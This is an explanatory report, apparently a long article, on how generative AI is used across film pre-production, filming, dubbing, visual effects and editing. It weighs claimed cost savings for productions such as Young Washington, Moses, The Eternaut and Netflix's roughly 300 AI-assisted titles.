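The results do not transfer easily to a feature screenplay, which may run to 20,000 words. A 450-word passage is about 2 percent of that, and the instructions already specified its content. It cannot show whether a clue in the first act matters in the third, or whether a character changes believably in between. A screenwriter's collected scripts may also provide much less training text than a novelist's books.

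Studies of longer AI fiction do not fill that gap. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) compared AI methods on stories of 20 and 100 pages, but language models scored the stories, and people checked only samples of the models' notes and scores. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people read 15 complete AI stories. They gave the best of three systems 84.5 out of 100 and the worst about 80. Automatic scores averaged 5.7 points higher than the human ones, and readers' scores for plot differed from each other by 7.5 points on average, more than the difference between the best and worst systems.

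Screenplay tests have similar limits. *CML-Bench* (2025) draws on 100 excerpts from classic films, and the *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026), which covers the newer GPT-5.2, uses another model as its judge. None of this work shows whether a complete script by a current model would be as good as a professional's, or whether a screenwriter working with one would finish a good script sooner.

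### One scene from page to storyboard

Wei and colleagues gave volunteers a six-line scene in which Ethan, 37, and Olivia, 34, talk about a choice they regret. A script breakdown of that page lists two actors, one location and no props. The model instructions in *VideoMemory* (2026) require each shot description to state the action, location, characters and props. The dialogue doesn't say where the couple are, so the software would have to guess or leave a gap. One pair of volunteers added the sound of waves and seagulls. If the production films on a real beach, somebody has to add tides, permits and wind noise to the plan, none of which the dialogue mentions.

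The next step is a shot list. *Camera Artist* (2026) instructs a model to choose each shot's size, framing, angle, lighting, composition and camera movement. The table is an example shot list based on the pair's seven panels, with invented camera entries.

| Shot | Sound or line | Possible camera entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waves and seagulls | Wide shot of both on the beach, camera still |
| 2 | Ethan asks whether they chose wrongly | Medium shot of Ethan, looking right |
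| 3 | Olivia admits that saying no would be a lie | Medium shot of Olivia, looking left |
| 4 | Ethan says they are good at lying to themselves | Close-up of Ethan, looking right |
| 5 | Olivia says that some paths don't lead back | Close-up of Olivia, who turns to the water |
| 6 | Ethan asks if she would risk it again | Ethan seen past Olivia, who still faces the water |
| 7 | Olivia says that neither can afford another gamble | Wide shot, camera slowly pulling back |

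Shot 6 depends on shot 5 because Olivia has turned away. *FilmWorld* (2026) handles such dependencies by deriving the start of each shot from the end of the previous one. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a written plan also makes mistakes easier to trace. If Olivia faces Ethan in the image for shot 6, the director can check whether the error came from the plan or the image generator.

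CineVision makes storyboards by searching a film database for existing shots that match the script. The user picks a set of these shots and changes the background, lighting, faces and costumes, and an image model redraws the frames. The images don't specify focal length, aperture or camera height, and the system doesn't check continuity. The cinematographer still has to write the shot list and confirm the eye-lines, because two characters who both face the right of the frame in their close-ups would seem to be talking to somebody else.

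Wei and colleagues tested CineVision with 12 pairs, each a director and a cinematographer. Four pairs used CineVision, four used the image generator DALL·E 3 and four drew by hand, and each pair had 50 minutes for the task. On a seven-point scale, CineVision users rated their method's time saving at 6.0, compared with 4.75 among DALL·E 3 users and 4.38 among those who drew. They rated how well their partners understood their intentions at 6.5, compared with 5.12 and 4.13. Ratings of overall experience did not differ significantly.

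Only one pair in each group had professional experience. The results are ratings and comments, with no task times, and people who drew badly had to draw for themselves. The test suggests that the system helps amateurs communicate, but it can't show a saving over a professional storyboard artist.

### Concept art and previsualisation

For concept art, a designer can give an image model a description and reference pictures to generate possible sets, costumes or creatures. Producers can use these images before they have money for a design team. A former streaming executive told McKinsey that people now arrive at pitches with clearer visual directions. Adobe trains models for individual owners of films and characters, which could help keep a series' designs consistent. However, a convincing picture of a staircase has no measurements, and the staircase it shows may not connect to the floor above.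 The production designer has to turn the picture into a design that carpenters can build within the budget.

Previsualisation adds movement to storyboards. In *PrevizWhiz* (2026), the user arranges a rough 3D scene and adds character motion, and a generative model turns the result into stylised video. Filmmakers who tried it could set up scenes easily and refine them step by step, but the study also found delays, inconsistent output and fear of losing work. Starting from a 3D scene rather than a written prompt keeps distances and camera positions explicit, though someone must still check that a real camera would fit where the scene places it.

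### Schedules and budgets

A scheduler combines the script breakdown with actors' availability, access to locations and limits on working hours to produce an order of filming. Software can group scenes by location and flag an actor booked in two places at once. Judging how long each shot will take is harder. If the director wants to film a scene at sunset, the crew may have less than an hour of suitable light for seven shots. The assistant director then has to ask for a second evening, fewer shots or artificial light.

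TheWrap found Quilty more useful for budgets than for judging quality. Its recommended budgets can be set against what the films cost.

| Film | Recommended budget | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | $12 million | $15 million |
| *Barbie* | $145 million | $130–145 million |
| *Sinners* | $65 million | $100 million |
| *Die Hard* | $120 million | $28 million, in 1988 dollars |

The *Die Hard* figures are not comparable, because Quilty assumes a release in 2027 or 2028. For the other films, Quilty's budget is close for *Barbie*, 20 percent too low for *Christy* and 35 percent too low for *Sinners*. Quilty's co-founder says that the software removes identifying information, but a script about Barbie is hard to disguise, so that figure may have come from the model's training data. A recommended budget may also be advice on what to spend rather than a forecast. A producer would still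 need real quotes for cast, crew and locations before raising money.

### Does better planning shorten the shoot?

McKinsey wrote in late 2025 that AI storyboards, 3D set models and camera planning can shorten filming and reduce reshoots. It based this on interviews and named no production that filmed for fewer days. One interviewee, a vice president at Adobe, which sells tools for this purpose, expects a shift from "fix it in post" to "fix it in pre". Early adopters report mid-single-digit productivity gains across pre-production, but this does not establish that they saved time on set. Wei and colleagues say their own system still needs long studies with full crews.

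The possible saving is large enough to justify such studies. The $220 million film in Olsberg•SPI's sample cost about $2 million per shooting day, assuming the crew worked five days a week. Cutting a day would save less than that, because many fees and set costs would stay the same, but the saving could still pay for a lot of planning.

Planning can prevent only some delays. A clear shot list helps when a crew would otherwise wait for the director to choose an angle, but not when rain stops filming. Reshoots often have a different cause, since a scene can go exactly to plan and still not work in the film, as happened with the plane crash in *Sahara*. Even a perfect storyboard of the crash alone might not have revealed the problem, but a rough version of the whole film, like those animation studios edit, might have. AI could make such versions affordable for more live-action films. AI could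 also lengthen a shoot if a director sees ten versions of a scene and decides to film three.

A television series would be a good place to test AI planning because the same crew films many similar episodes. A producer could use AI planning on alternate episodes, then compare scheduled days, actual days, reshoots and extra preparation hours.

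## Filming, acting and dubbing

Filming is the hardest stage to automate because it records what people do in front of a camera. Better planning may shorten a shoot, but a crew still has to carry it out. A scene may depend on an actor's pause before answering a question, which the storyboard can leave out and the director may discover only during the shoot. The executives McKinsey interviewed also blamed the slow uptake of AI in filming on the limits of the tools, protections for performers and worries about what viewers want.

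AI can replace the actors' surroundings more easily than the actors themselves. A former studio executive told McKinsey that filming a car chase used to require closing parts of a city for two months, and that a production could re-create the streets virtually instead. Software can also do the lighting. USC Viterbi's *Bringing Digital Light to Live-Action Filmmaking* (2025) describes a method that greatly reduces the cost of lighting a performance, though the method still requires actors, cameras and microphones.

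### *Young Washington*

*Young Washington*, a drama about George Washington's early military career, opened in American cinemas in July 2026. Its director, Jon Erwin, also runs Innovative Dreams, a production company that his studio, Wonder Project, founded with the AI company Luma. The news agency AFP called the film the first feature built on the two companies' new process (eNCA, *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI*, 2026). The crew films the actors without a green screen or motion-capture suits, and AI generates a realistic world around them. The director sees the result within minutes and can shoot another take.

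Erwin described a more conventional shoot to Variety, in an interview that Hiru News reprinted. In one scene, Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. The crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, added a raft and prop ice, and filmed the actors close up in water that wasn't cold. Generative tools then helped create the wider shots, in which the pool becomes a large river. AI removed the danger and the need to film elsewhere, but the production still paid for the pool, the raft and the actors.

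The team used AI on about 100 shots. A two-hour film often has 1,000 to 2,000 shots, so this was perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the total. Some were establishing shots, which show where a scene takes place. In others, AI made rented cannons appear to fire. Erwin had enough extras on set for the crowds and used older effects software to multiply them in wide shots.

Erwin had failed to capture one scene during the main shoot, so he filmed two Wonder Project executives in street clothes and used AI to put them in British uniforms and on horseback. This was close to an automated reshoot, and the production didn't have to hire horses, fit costumes or reassemble a crew. The same method would be much riskier for a scene that depended on the two soldiers' acting.

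Erwin employed five AI artists and an AI producer, but the interview doesn't give the total crew size or the number of shooting days. Screen Daily listed the film as shooting in Ireland and Virginia from August 2025. Without the number of shooting days or a comparable budget, outsiders can't work out how much AI saved.

By late July the film had taken more than $40 million, double its $20 million production budget, according to eNCA, and its total later reached about $47 million. Cinemas usually keep around half of ticket sales, so the distributor's share would roughly cover the production budget and leave little for advertising. Home viewing may bring in more. The result shows that an audience will pay to see a film with some AI shots in it, but a period drama with the same budget and Ben Kingsley might have done equally well with ordinary effects.

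### Generating the setting during the shoot

The process that AFP described fits *The Old Stories: Moses*, Erwin's three-part biblical series starring Kingsley, better than it fits *Young Washington*. Luma (2026) names *Moses* as the first project to use the process, and Erwin shot the series in March 2026, months after filming began on *Young Washington*.

The series builds on a method that *The Mandalorian* made famous in 2019, in which actors perform in front of huge LED screens showing a digital landscape. Artists used to spend months building each landscape before the shoot. In the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, Erwin said his team can make the digital material in three or four days instead of ten weeks, so it can generate a setting while filming continues. Editors and AI artists on the studio floor receive the footage and show the cast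 and director a nearly finished sequence within minutes. Erwin can therefore catch mistakes, such as Kingsley looking at the wrong part of a wave, while the actor is still in costume.

For the parting of the Red Sea, the team wrote prompts for 18 versions of the water in less than an hour, and Kingsley reacted to a tidal wave on the screen around him. For the Egyptian palace, the crew stacked cardboard boxes as columns, which AI covered with carvings. The set had room for 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more people behind them.

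Accounts differ on motion capture. TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up* describes motion-captured actors, and Luma lists performance capture as part of the process, but AFP reported that actors wear no special suits. Both may be right, because software can now track a body from ordinary video without a suit.

| | *Young Washington* | *Moses* |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Ireland | A soundstage in Los Angeles |
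| Preparation | No figure given | Three weeks |
| Shoot | No figure given | One week |
| Crew | No total given; five AI artists | 100 people |
| Crowds | Extras, multiplied with older software | 20 extras, hundreds generated |
| Budget | About $20 million | Undisclosed |

Erwin claims that these methods are three to five times faster and cost less than 30 percent as much. His company rents out its stage and services to other studios, so he has an interest in the claim. The closest check is his earlier biblical series, *House of David*, which used 70 AI shots in its first season and 400 in its second. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, told the Miami Herald that each episode cost less than $5 million, and that studios had thought such a show needed $12–15 million. The higher figure is an opinion rather than the cost of an actual production, so the comparison can't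 confirm Erwin's percentage.

### Who is still needed on set

Erwin says the tools preserve "the relationship between the actor, the director and the camera". This seems fair for *Moses*, since Kingsley acted every scene and a crew filmed him. But most people on a large shoot work outside that relationship, including carpenters, drivers, the boat captains and camel master of *Sahara*, and the extras who would have stood behind the first 20.

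When the Miami Herald asked about those extras, Erwin replied that nobody would have made *Moses* without AI. This is plausible, but it weakens his claim about costs. If nobody would have made the series conventionally, the lower cost persuaded Amazon to commission it, but no studio kept the 70 percent as savings.

He also expects cheaper productions to bring work back to Los Angeles, where he says *Moses* employs 600 people. The Miami Herald reported a crew of 100, and his larger figure may include work before and after filming. The effect on crews depends on how many extra productions studios order. If a one-week shoot like that of *Moses* replaced an eight-week conventional shoot with the same crew, studios would have to make eight such productions to keep that crew equally busy.

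Christopher Nolan filmed *The Odyssey* on three continents, and Matt Damon, who starred in it, doubts that people will "be given the resources to shoot movies that way for much longer". The film's worldwide sales reached $1.55 billion by the end of August, according to Fortune, which gives studios a good reason to keep paying for such large shoots. Its success may not help many other directors, though. *Who thought you should shoot a movie here?* (Watson, 2026) reports Damon's remark that only Nolan would make a film this way.

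Damon's worry applies more strongly to directors without Nolan's record. A studio considering a $60 million historical drama can now ask why the crew needs to travel, and a director who can't promise a billion dollars in sales will struggle to answer. *Young Washington* suggests a compromise in which a production still films in one country and generates the parts it can't reach with AI.

### How to make a digital replica

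A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real, identifiable performer's voice or likeness. When the performer is available, the traditional way to copy a face starts with a scan:

1. The actor sits inside a ring of cameras and lights, which photograph the face from many angles, and holds a series of expressions.
2. Software finds the same points on the skin in several photographs and calculates where each point lies in space. Together the points form a 3D surface.
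3. Artists clean up the surface, reproduce how the skin reflects light, and add eyes, teeth and hair.
4. A rigger adds controls that mix the scanned expressions.
5. The actor, a double or an animator supplies a performance that moves the controls. The computer renders the face, and artists fit it into the shot.

In its simplest form, the mixing in step 4 is addition:

face = neutral face + w₁ × (smile − neutral face) + w₂ × (frown − neutral face) + …

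Each weight *w* usually runs from 0 (none of that expression) to 1 (all of it). A weight of 0.5 on the smile moves every point on the face halfway from its resting position to its smiling one. Real skin doesn't move in straight lines, so artists add corrections for combinations of expressions that look wrong.

Without a scan, a team can train a model on existing footage. One common method, face swapping, uses a network called an encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two decoders, which turn such numbers back into pictures. One decoder learns to rebuild the actor's face and the other learns to rebuild the double's. Because they share an encoder, the numbers tend to describe things that both faces can do, such as turning left or opening the mouth. The team then sends the double's picture through the actor's decoder:

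new face = actor's decoder(encoder(double's face))

The decoder renders the actor's face with the double's movements. The effects company Rising Sun Pictures used machine learning of this general kind to put actors' faces on stunt performers in six sequences of Marvel's *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* (2021). According to Film Stories' *20 films that have used Artificial Intelligence, and how*, the company used 30,000 face images across five characters, or about 6,000 per character. If none of an actor's images shows the face from below while shouting, the model has to extrapolate that view from the other images.

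Newer video models can work from a few reference pictures, which reduces the training needed but means the model must generate more detail that the pictures don't show. A production team can copy a voice with text-to-speech or by converting another actor's performance into that voice. Actors' contracts set different rules for using scans, which require the performer to be present, and using old footage, which does not.

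### How a synthetic performer differs

A synthetic performer looks like a human actor but is not recognisable as any real one. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, whose launch in 2025 angered many actors. A designer generates faces from a written description, picks one, and makes more pictures of it from other angles. These pictures are used as reference images or extra training data to keep the face the same from shot to shot. Movement and speech can come from a prompt or from a filmed actor whose face never appears.

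The same video model can produce both a replica and a synthetic performer. A team making a replica can compare it with footage of the real person and see, for example, that the jaw is too wide. A synthetic performer has no real counterpart, so the team instead checks that the face matches earlier footage of the same character and doesn't resemble a real person. Such a resemblance can occur because the model learned from pictures of real people.

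Historical figures fall between the two. *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (Orland, 2026) describes a series of short videos with AI avatars of George Washington and Benjamin Franklin. Viewers may recognise both men from portraits, but no recording exists of how either moved or spoke.

### Long dialogue and close-ups

AI-generated people can now look convincing in short scenes. eNCA cites recent advertisements and short films as evidence that AI video with human characters has "crossed a real threshold". DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg said that AI output was "slop" until very recently but had changed within a couple of months, according to TechRadar's *There is nothing like human*. He was launching an AI studio at the time, so he had an interest in promoting the technology.

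Length alone no longer prevents a production from being AI-generated. In 2025, the Indian company Jiostar released a whole season of an AI-generated series, *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, who runs Jiostar's generative AI content, acknowledged that audiences didn't connect with the series as the company had hoped, though he told TheWrap that Indian viewers don't care whether a show uses AI.

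Sustained dialogue is harder because the shots have to work together. If a model generates ten seconds at a time, a three-minute scene of a couple arguing over dinner needs at least 18 clips. If each clip only had to be good enough on its own, and four in five were, the team would need about 23 attempts, which would cost little. But the wife should also look a little more suspicious in each close-up, including those in which she only listens, and a new version of the seventh clip may no longer lead into the eighth.

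On *Moses*, Erwin used AI to make Kingsley look younger but kept the actor's performance, because he considers small facial expressions too intricate to generate. He also objects to replacing actors on principle, so his choice is weak evidence of a technical limit. For now, changing the appearance of a real performance gives a director more control than generating a new one, because the actor has already provided the timing and reactions.

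### Dubbing and altered voices

Dubbing replaces the dialogue in an existing performance with dialogue in another language. An automated system first separates the dialogue from the music and effects. Speech recognition transcribes the dialogue and records who speaks and when. A language model translates the lines, and a voice model speaks them, often in a clone of the original actor's voice. Some systems then hide the lower half of the actor's face and generate a new mouth to match the new speech.

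Mistakes in automated dubbing carry over from one step to the next. If speech recognition transcribes "can't" as "can", even an accurate translation of the transcript will reverse the line's meaning. Translation also requires context from outside the line. In French, two detectives must call each other either *tu* or *vous*, and a system that translates each line separately may switch between them. The translated line may also be too long. If a 1.8-second English line takes 2.4 seconds in German, the voice has to speak a third faster or the translator has to cut some words.

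Engineers can test each step of automated dubbing separately by counting misrecognised words, asking bilingual speakers to grade the translation, and measuring how closely the lips follow the sound. A dub can do well on all three tests and still sound flat. In *Dubbing in Practice*, Brannon, Virkar and Thompson (2023) studied about 320 hours of professionally dubbed video from 54 titles. They concluded that a natural voice and a good translation matter more than exact lip-sync, which suggests that developers should improve the vocal performance first.

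In March 2025 Amazon announced a trial of AI-aided dubbing on Prime Video, with human specialists checking the quality. The trial covered 12 licensed films and series that would otherwise have had no dub, in English and Latin American Spanish. Later that year Amazon added AI English dubs to several anime titles, including *Banana Fish*, and withdrew them after viewers mocked the lifeless delivery and voice actors objected. In January 2026 producers told McKinsey that they were already using AI for dubbing, but they gave no quality scores.

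Productions can also use the lip-altering step without a cloned voice. For the May 2025 American release of a Swedish science-fiction film, titled *Watch the Skies*, the original actors re-recorded their lines in English, and software from the company Flawless changed their mouth movements to match. This costs more than a fully automatic dub because the actors must return to the studio, but it keeps their acting in both languages.

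Voice conversion can also correct a performance in its original language. The editor of *The Brutalist* (2024) used Respeecher's software to correct sounds in Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian dialogue. The film drew controversy over its use of AI, even though most respondents to a survey described by Duke University accepted AI for translation and dubbing. The correction changed far less of the sound than a dub does, but it altered performances that audiences and award voters were judging as the actors' own.

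## Visual effects and editing

Effects artists often have to replace most of a picture while keeping the actor in it, whereas the editor of *The Brutalist* could correct one vowel without changing the rest of the line. Generative AI can speed up individual steps of effects work, or it can generate the finished image and skip several steps. Skipping steps can save more, but it gives artists less control when a director asks for changes.

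### Making one effects shot

Suppose a five-second shot follows a woman running down a street while a building collapses behind her. The crew films the woman on a real street, and effects artists add the collapse.

They begin by working out how the camera moved, so that the digital building stays in place. Tracking software follows fixed points, such as the corners of windows, through the footage and calculates a camera path that fits their movement. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

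shift in the picture = focal length × sideways camera movement ÷ distance

When the camera moves to the side, a lamp post 2 metres away shifts ten times as far across the picture as a wall 20 metres away. An error in the calculated camera path makes a digital building added to the shot appear to slide against the real street.

Suppose a shot shows a digital building collapsing behind a woman filmed outdoors. An artist cuts her out of the footage so that the dust can pass behind her, outlining her and adjusting the outline frame by frame (rotoscoping). Five seconds of film contain 120 frames, and her hair falls differently in each one. Other artists model the building in 3D, add surface textures and simulate the falling pieces. Lighting artists match the digital light to the real sun, then render the building, debris, dust and shadows as separate layers.

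A compositor combines the layers with the footage. For each pixel, the software calculates:

final colour = α × woman + (1 − α) × background

Here α is the share of the pixel that the woman covers. If a strand of hair covers 30 percent of a pixel, the result is 30 percent hair colour and 70 percent dust. A bad outline leaves a thin halo of the old street around her head.

Each step in visual effects work depends on the ones before it, which makes late changes expensive. McGinness writes in *How AI is Rewriting VFX Pipelines* that even simple changes used to spread through rotoscoping, layout, lighting and compositing. If the director wants a building one storey taller, the modellers, lighting artists and compositor all have to redo part of their work.

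### What AI shortens and what it skips

| Step | How a model can shorten it | What happens if a video model generates the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the camera | Estimates the camera path when the footage has few clear points | No separate step, but the new building may drift against the real street |
| Cutting out the woman | Follows her outline from a few marked frames, and an artist corrects the hair and blur | Still necessary if the production wants to keep her filmed image untouched |
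| Modelling and textures | Drafts surfaces and rough 3D objects | Skipped, so the team has no building to show from another angle |
| Simulating the collapse | Approximates slow physical calculations | Skipped, and the motion imitates collapses in the training videos |
| Lighting and rendering | Estimates the real light and cleans up grainy renders | Skipped, because light and shadow come with the picture |
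| Compositing | Suggests matching colour, blur and grain | Much shorter, but with few separate layers to adjust |

Eyeline, an effects company owned by Netflix, still mainly used the ordinary effects process in 2025. TheWrap (2025) reported that most of its AI work replaced tools within that process or helped with early designs. For example, its researchers built FlashDepth, which estimates how far each part of a video frame is from the camera. A compositor can use those distances to make dust look thicker in front of the far end of a street than in front of a nearby door.

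FXiation Digitals, an effects vendor, considers AI-generated textures a useful base for artists to refine. But it says AI tools create more problems than they solve in jobs such as complex compositing, because an artist has to match lighting and reflections that change as people move. The company has a reason to defend the work it sells, but it also uses AI tools.

### Why the last part of a shot costs the most

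Mohsen Mousavi, a vice president at Eyeline, spoke about generative AI in production at the VIEW Conference in Turin in October 2026 (VIEW Conference, *Mohsen Mousavi*, 2026). He said that generative models can do 60 to 70 percent of the work, according to *«Не просто жмём кнопки»* ("We don't just press buttons"), a summary of Variety's report by the Russian film site Фильм Про. The remaining work is keeping faces and objects stable between frames, reaching the required resolution and giving the director full control.

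This percentage is not necessarily the share of time saved. A conventional shot might take 20 working days, with 8 for the first two-thirds of the tasks and 12 for the final corrections. If a model did the first part instantly, the team would save 40 percent of its time. If the generated picture were harder to correct and the corrections took 15 days, the saving would fall to 25 percent.

Corrections take so long because a shot has to meet many requirements at once. A supervisor might have 20, such as the direction of the sun and the moment when the roof gives way. If a generated version had a 95 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only 36 percent of the time. The team would need about three attempts on average, which is little work. The work grows when the director likes a version but asks for less dust near the doorway. In a layered shot,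 the compositor can thin the dust there without changing anything else. Generating the shot again may also change the falling roof, so someone has to recheck the other 19 requirements.

Artists can limit a model's changes to a marked area, but the dust crosses that area's edge and casts shadows outside it. Repeating a generation with identical settings can reproduce the same picture exactly, but the director wants a slightly different one.

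Water is particularly hard to generate. Mousavi said that models still produce unpredictable water, and that effects artists often need liquid to break the laws of physics for a scene. Eyeline wants artists to be able to set the liquid's thickness, speed and foam at chosen moments. Jon Erwin's team generated many versions of the Red Sea for *Moses*, which works well if one version is right, but less well if the director wants to change when a wave breaks.

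Generated images also have to match the detail and colour of the filmed shots around them. Generated video may flicker when enlarged. Ordinary 8-bit video stores only 256 levels each of red, green and blue. If a colourist makes a dark scene four times brighter, the 16 darkest levels spread over a range of about 64, and a smooth evening sky can break into visible bands. Cinema cameras record many more levels. Saving an 8-bit picture in a higher-precision format does not restore the missing levels, though some newer generators can produce higher-precision files from the start.

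*The Limits of Disruption*, a study based on news coverage from the first half of 2025 and interviews with effects workers, found similar limits. Practitioners valued AI mainly for early ideas and quick prototypes. Unpredictable output, high standards of detail, the need for continuity and legal risk restricted its use for final images. Models have improved since then, and Netflix now reports that most of its AI use is in post-production. But Mousavi named some of the same obstacles more than a year later, even though his employer has reason to emphasise progress.

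Eyeline combines filmed and generated material. Фильм Про reports that it does not create shots from a text prompt alone. Actors can perform on sparse sets under flat light, and artists later change the surroundings, lighting or camera position while keeping the performance. This resembles Erwin's method, but Erwin wants to see a nearly finished picture during the shoot, while Eyeline can make more of the decisions afterwards. Deciding later gives the director freedom, but it could also add rounds of changes in post-production, where they already take the most time.

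### Retouching, editing and colour

Models have an easier task when they change only a small part of the filmed image. The makers of *Here* (2024) used a generative tool called Metaphysic Live to make Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger, according to VFX Voice's *AI/VFX Roundtable* (2025). Invezz (2025) reported that Netflix's *Happy Gilmore 2* also used AI to make characters look younger.

Effects companies used machine learning on faces well before today's video generators. In VFX Voice's *Rapid Evolution at the Intersection of AI and VFX*, published around 2023, an effects specialist who had worked on *She-Hulk* said that such software had been used for about five years to help with facial animation, face swaps and the movement of cloth. The latest tools therefore replace some work that was already partly automated, so comparing them with fully manual retouching would exaggerate their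 effect.

To remove a safety wire from a shot, software has to fill in whatever the wire hid. If the camera moves, the hidden background usually appears in another frame, and the software can copy it. If an object hides part of the background for the whole shot, a generative model has to invent that part. The model also has to remove the object's shadow and its reflection in any window. FXiation Digitals finds that AI handles straightforward removals reasonably well, which leaves artists more time for the difficult ones.

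In editing, language and speech models can transcribe the footage, find every take of a line and assemble a rough cut of a scene from the script. The editor still has to watch the takes, because a transcript leaves out details of the performance, such as an actor's well-timed hesitation. A video model can add half a second to a shot that ends too early, provided that nothing important happens in the added frames.

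Editors could save more money by using rough AI effects to decide which finished effects they need. In the street scene, an editor might insert a rough generated collapse and find that three of the planned five seconds are enough. Cutting the other two would leave artists with 48 fewer frames to finish.

Colour correction gives generative models less to do. A colourist changes brightness and colour with numerical controls that work quickly and give the same result every time. A model can suggest settings that match one shot to another, and the colourist can then adjust them. Moving the light to the other side of a face is much harder. For a matt surface,

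brightness = surface colour × strength of the light × cos(angle)

where the angle is between the direction of the light and a line pointing straight out from the surface. The camera records only the result, so a dark patch could be a shadow or a dirty wall. Software has to separate the two before it can move the light. Eyeline's volumetric capture helps by recording a performance with many cameras, which provide much more information about the shape of the face and body.

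### *The Eternaut* and *The American Experiment*

The Argentine science-fiction series *The Eternaut* (2025) needed a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, but its makers had already committed the whole budget and had ten days left. Eyeline made the sequence with commercially available video models. Kevin Baillie, its head of studio at the time, told TheWrap that his team had estimated that traditional effects would cost about ten times as much. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that AI also made the work ten times faster.

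These figures compare the finished shot with an estimate of the conventional version, which was never made, and the estimate comes from the company that did the work. The series could not have afforded the conventional version. Without AI, its makers would probably have dropped the shot or staged something simpler. AI made the collapse affordable, but it did not save Netflix 90 percent of an effects budget.

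*The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary, contains much more of this material. Sarandos said that its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage took half the time and cost half as much as "previous options", IBC reported, but he did not define those options. They could be ordinary computer-generated battles or a filmed re-enactment with hundreds of extras, which would cost very different amounts. "AI-enhanced" is also vague, since it could describe a wholly generated battle or real footage with a crowd enlarged by AI.

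Sarandos added that the tools had let the makers expand the series in ways that would not have been feasible before, which weakens the claim of a saving. Suppose the older method would have cost $2 million and the makers would have refused to pay it. Spending $1 million on AI footage instead would have added 17 minutes of history to the series and $1 million to its budget, which may be worthwhile but is not a saving.

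The saving reported for the documentary is much smaller than the one for *The Eternaut*, even though the models had improved in the meantime. This may be because a single difficult shot is an unusually favourable case, while the documentary's 17 minutes would include plenty of ordinary material. The baselines may also differ too much for the two savings to be compared. Either way, the documentary's saving of half is probably the better guide to using AI for longer sequences.

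For Netflix's Brazilian football drama *Brasil 70*, Eyeline combined filmed people, conventional computer graphics and generated images to fill stadiums with crowds that react to the match. Mousavi said traditional methods would have made this "very, very difficult" within the budget, according to Фильм Про. Here too, the main benefit was a bigger scene for the same money, though no figure has been published.

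### What Netflix's 300 titles include

In July 2026 Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that productions had used "GenAI workflows" in roughly 300 of its titles that year, mostly in post-production. The letter sets no minimum amount of use, so a comedy that used AI only to erase one microphone could count as much as *The American Experiment*. The total also includes concept art and previsualisation, so some of the titles may contain no generated images.

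Netflix also does not say whether a title is a whole series or a single season, whether the 300 include programmes still in production, or whether older machine-learning tools for faces and cloth count as generative AI. Without a total number of titles counted the same way, nobody can calculate what share used AI.

Better record-keeping could account for part of the increase in Netflix titles reported to use generative AI. After *The Eternaut*, Netflix published guidelines that ask creators to flag early any generated material that audiences will see, according to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings*. Producers may now report small uses that previously went unrecorded. Still, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) rightly calls the disclosure a significant jump. Netflix had described *The Eternaut* as its first global title to use generative AI. If only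 a tenth of the roughly 300 titles had generated images on screen, that would be about 30 productions around a year later.

Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, report that Netflix's third-quarter revenue rose 12 percent, and that the company lowered its advertising forecast and plans to lay off about 6 percent of its workforce. They give no new count of titles made with AI. Netflix attributed the layoffs to wider "organizational changes", so they are not evidence that AI replaced effects artists.

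### What Netflix bought with InterPositive

In March 2026 Netflix acquired InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's film-technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million (Gerut, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, 2026). Netflix said the purpose was to provide its creators with "a broader set of GenAI tools" (*Q1 26 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). In July Sarandos said it was still "early days" for results and gave no savings figure.

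At the full price, Netflix would have paid more for one company than The Business Research Company expects to be spent worldwide on generative AI for films in 2026. But the price is small compared with Netflix's spending. Gerut estimates Netflix's 2026 content budget at up to $20 billion, so tools that saved 1 percent of that amount each year would recoup $600 million in three years, ignoring running costs. Because part of the budget goes to sports rights and licensed shows, the saving on new productions would have to be larger than 1 percent.

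The purchase also fits a move away from outside suppliers. In 2025 Baillie told TheWrap that Eyeline built no custom AI technology and used commercial video models under licence. By October 2026, according to Фильм Про, Eyeline was relying on its own models and research and avoiding ready-made generators. The two accounts may define in-house technology differently, since Eyeline already had a research division and its own way of combining commercial tools in 2025. Owning more of the technology would still protect Netflix from price increases and let it adapt the software to the corrections that take its artists longest.

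Netflix owns Eyeline, so it keeps any savings on its own series. Sarandos expects these to go into more programmes, and the company's content spending is rising by about 10 percent this year.

### A claimed saving of 95 percent

Sellers of AI tools promise much more than Netflix has reported. In *We can cut production costs by 95%*, Dean (2026) interviews Nikola Todorovic, a co-founder of Flow Studio, which makes software for putting computer-generated characters into filmed scenes. The 95% figure has no stated baseline, and Todorovic benefits if film-makers believe it.

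A claimed 95 percent saving in labour could be true of a single task. If an animator needs 20 hours to match a digital character to an actor's movements, and software reduces that to one hour of checking, the labour for that task falls by 95 percent. If the same shot needs another 40 hours of modelling, lighting and corrections, the saving on the whole shot is 19 hours out of 60, or 32 percent.

The claim is not believable for an ordinary live-action film. Special effects and post-production together took only 11 percent of *Sahara*'s budget, so making both free would still have left 89 percent of it to fund.

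In another version of the article's headline, Todorovic wants to "kill the $200m Movie". A 95 percent cut would reduce that budget to $10 million. Film-makers have worked with $10 million for decades by hiring cheaper actors, building fewer sets and writing smaller stories. A fair test of the software would compare two versions of the same film, with the same cast and the same standard for the finished shots.

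## Animation

Animation is more exposed to AI than live action. An animated film has no footage of actors to preserve, so a model could in principle replace any part of the picture.

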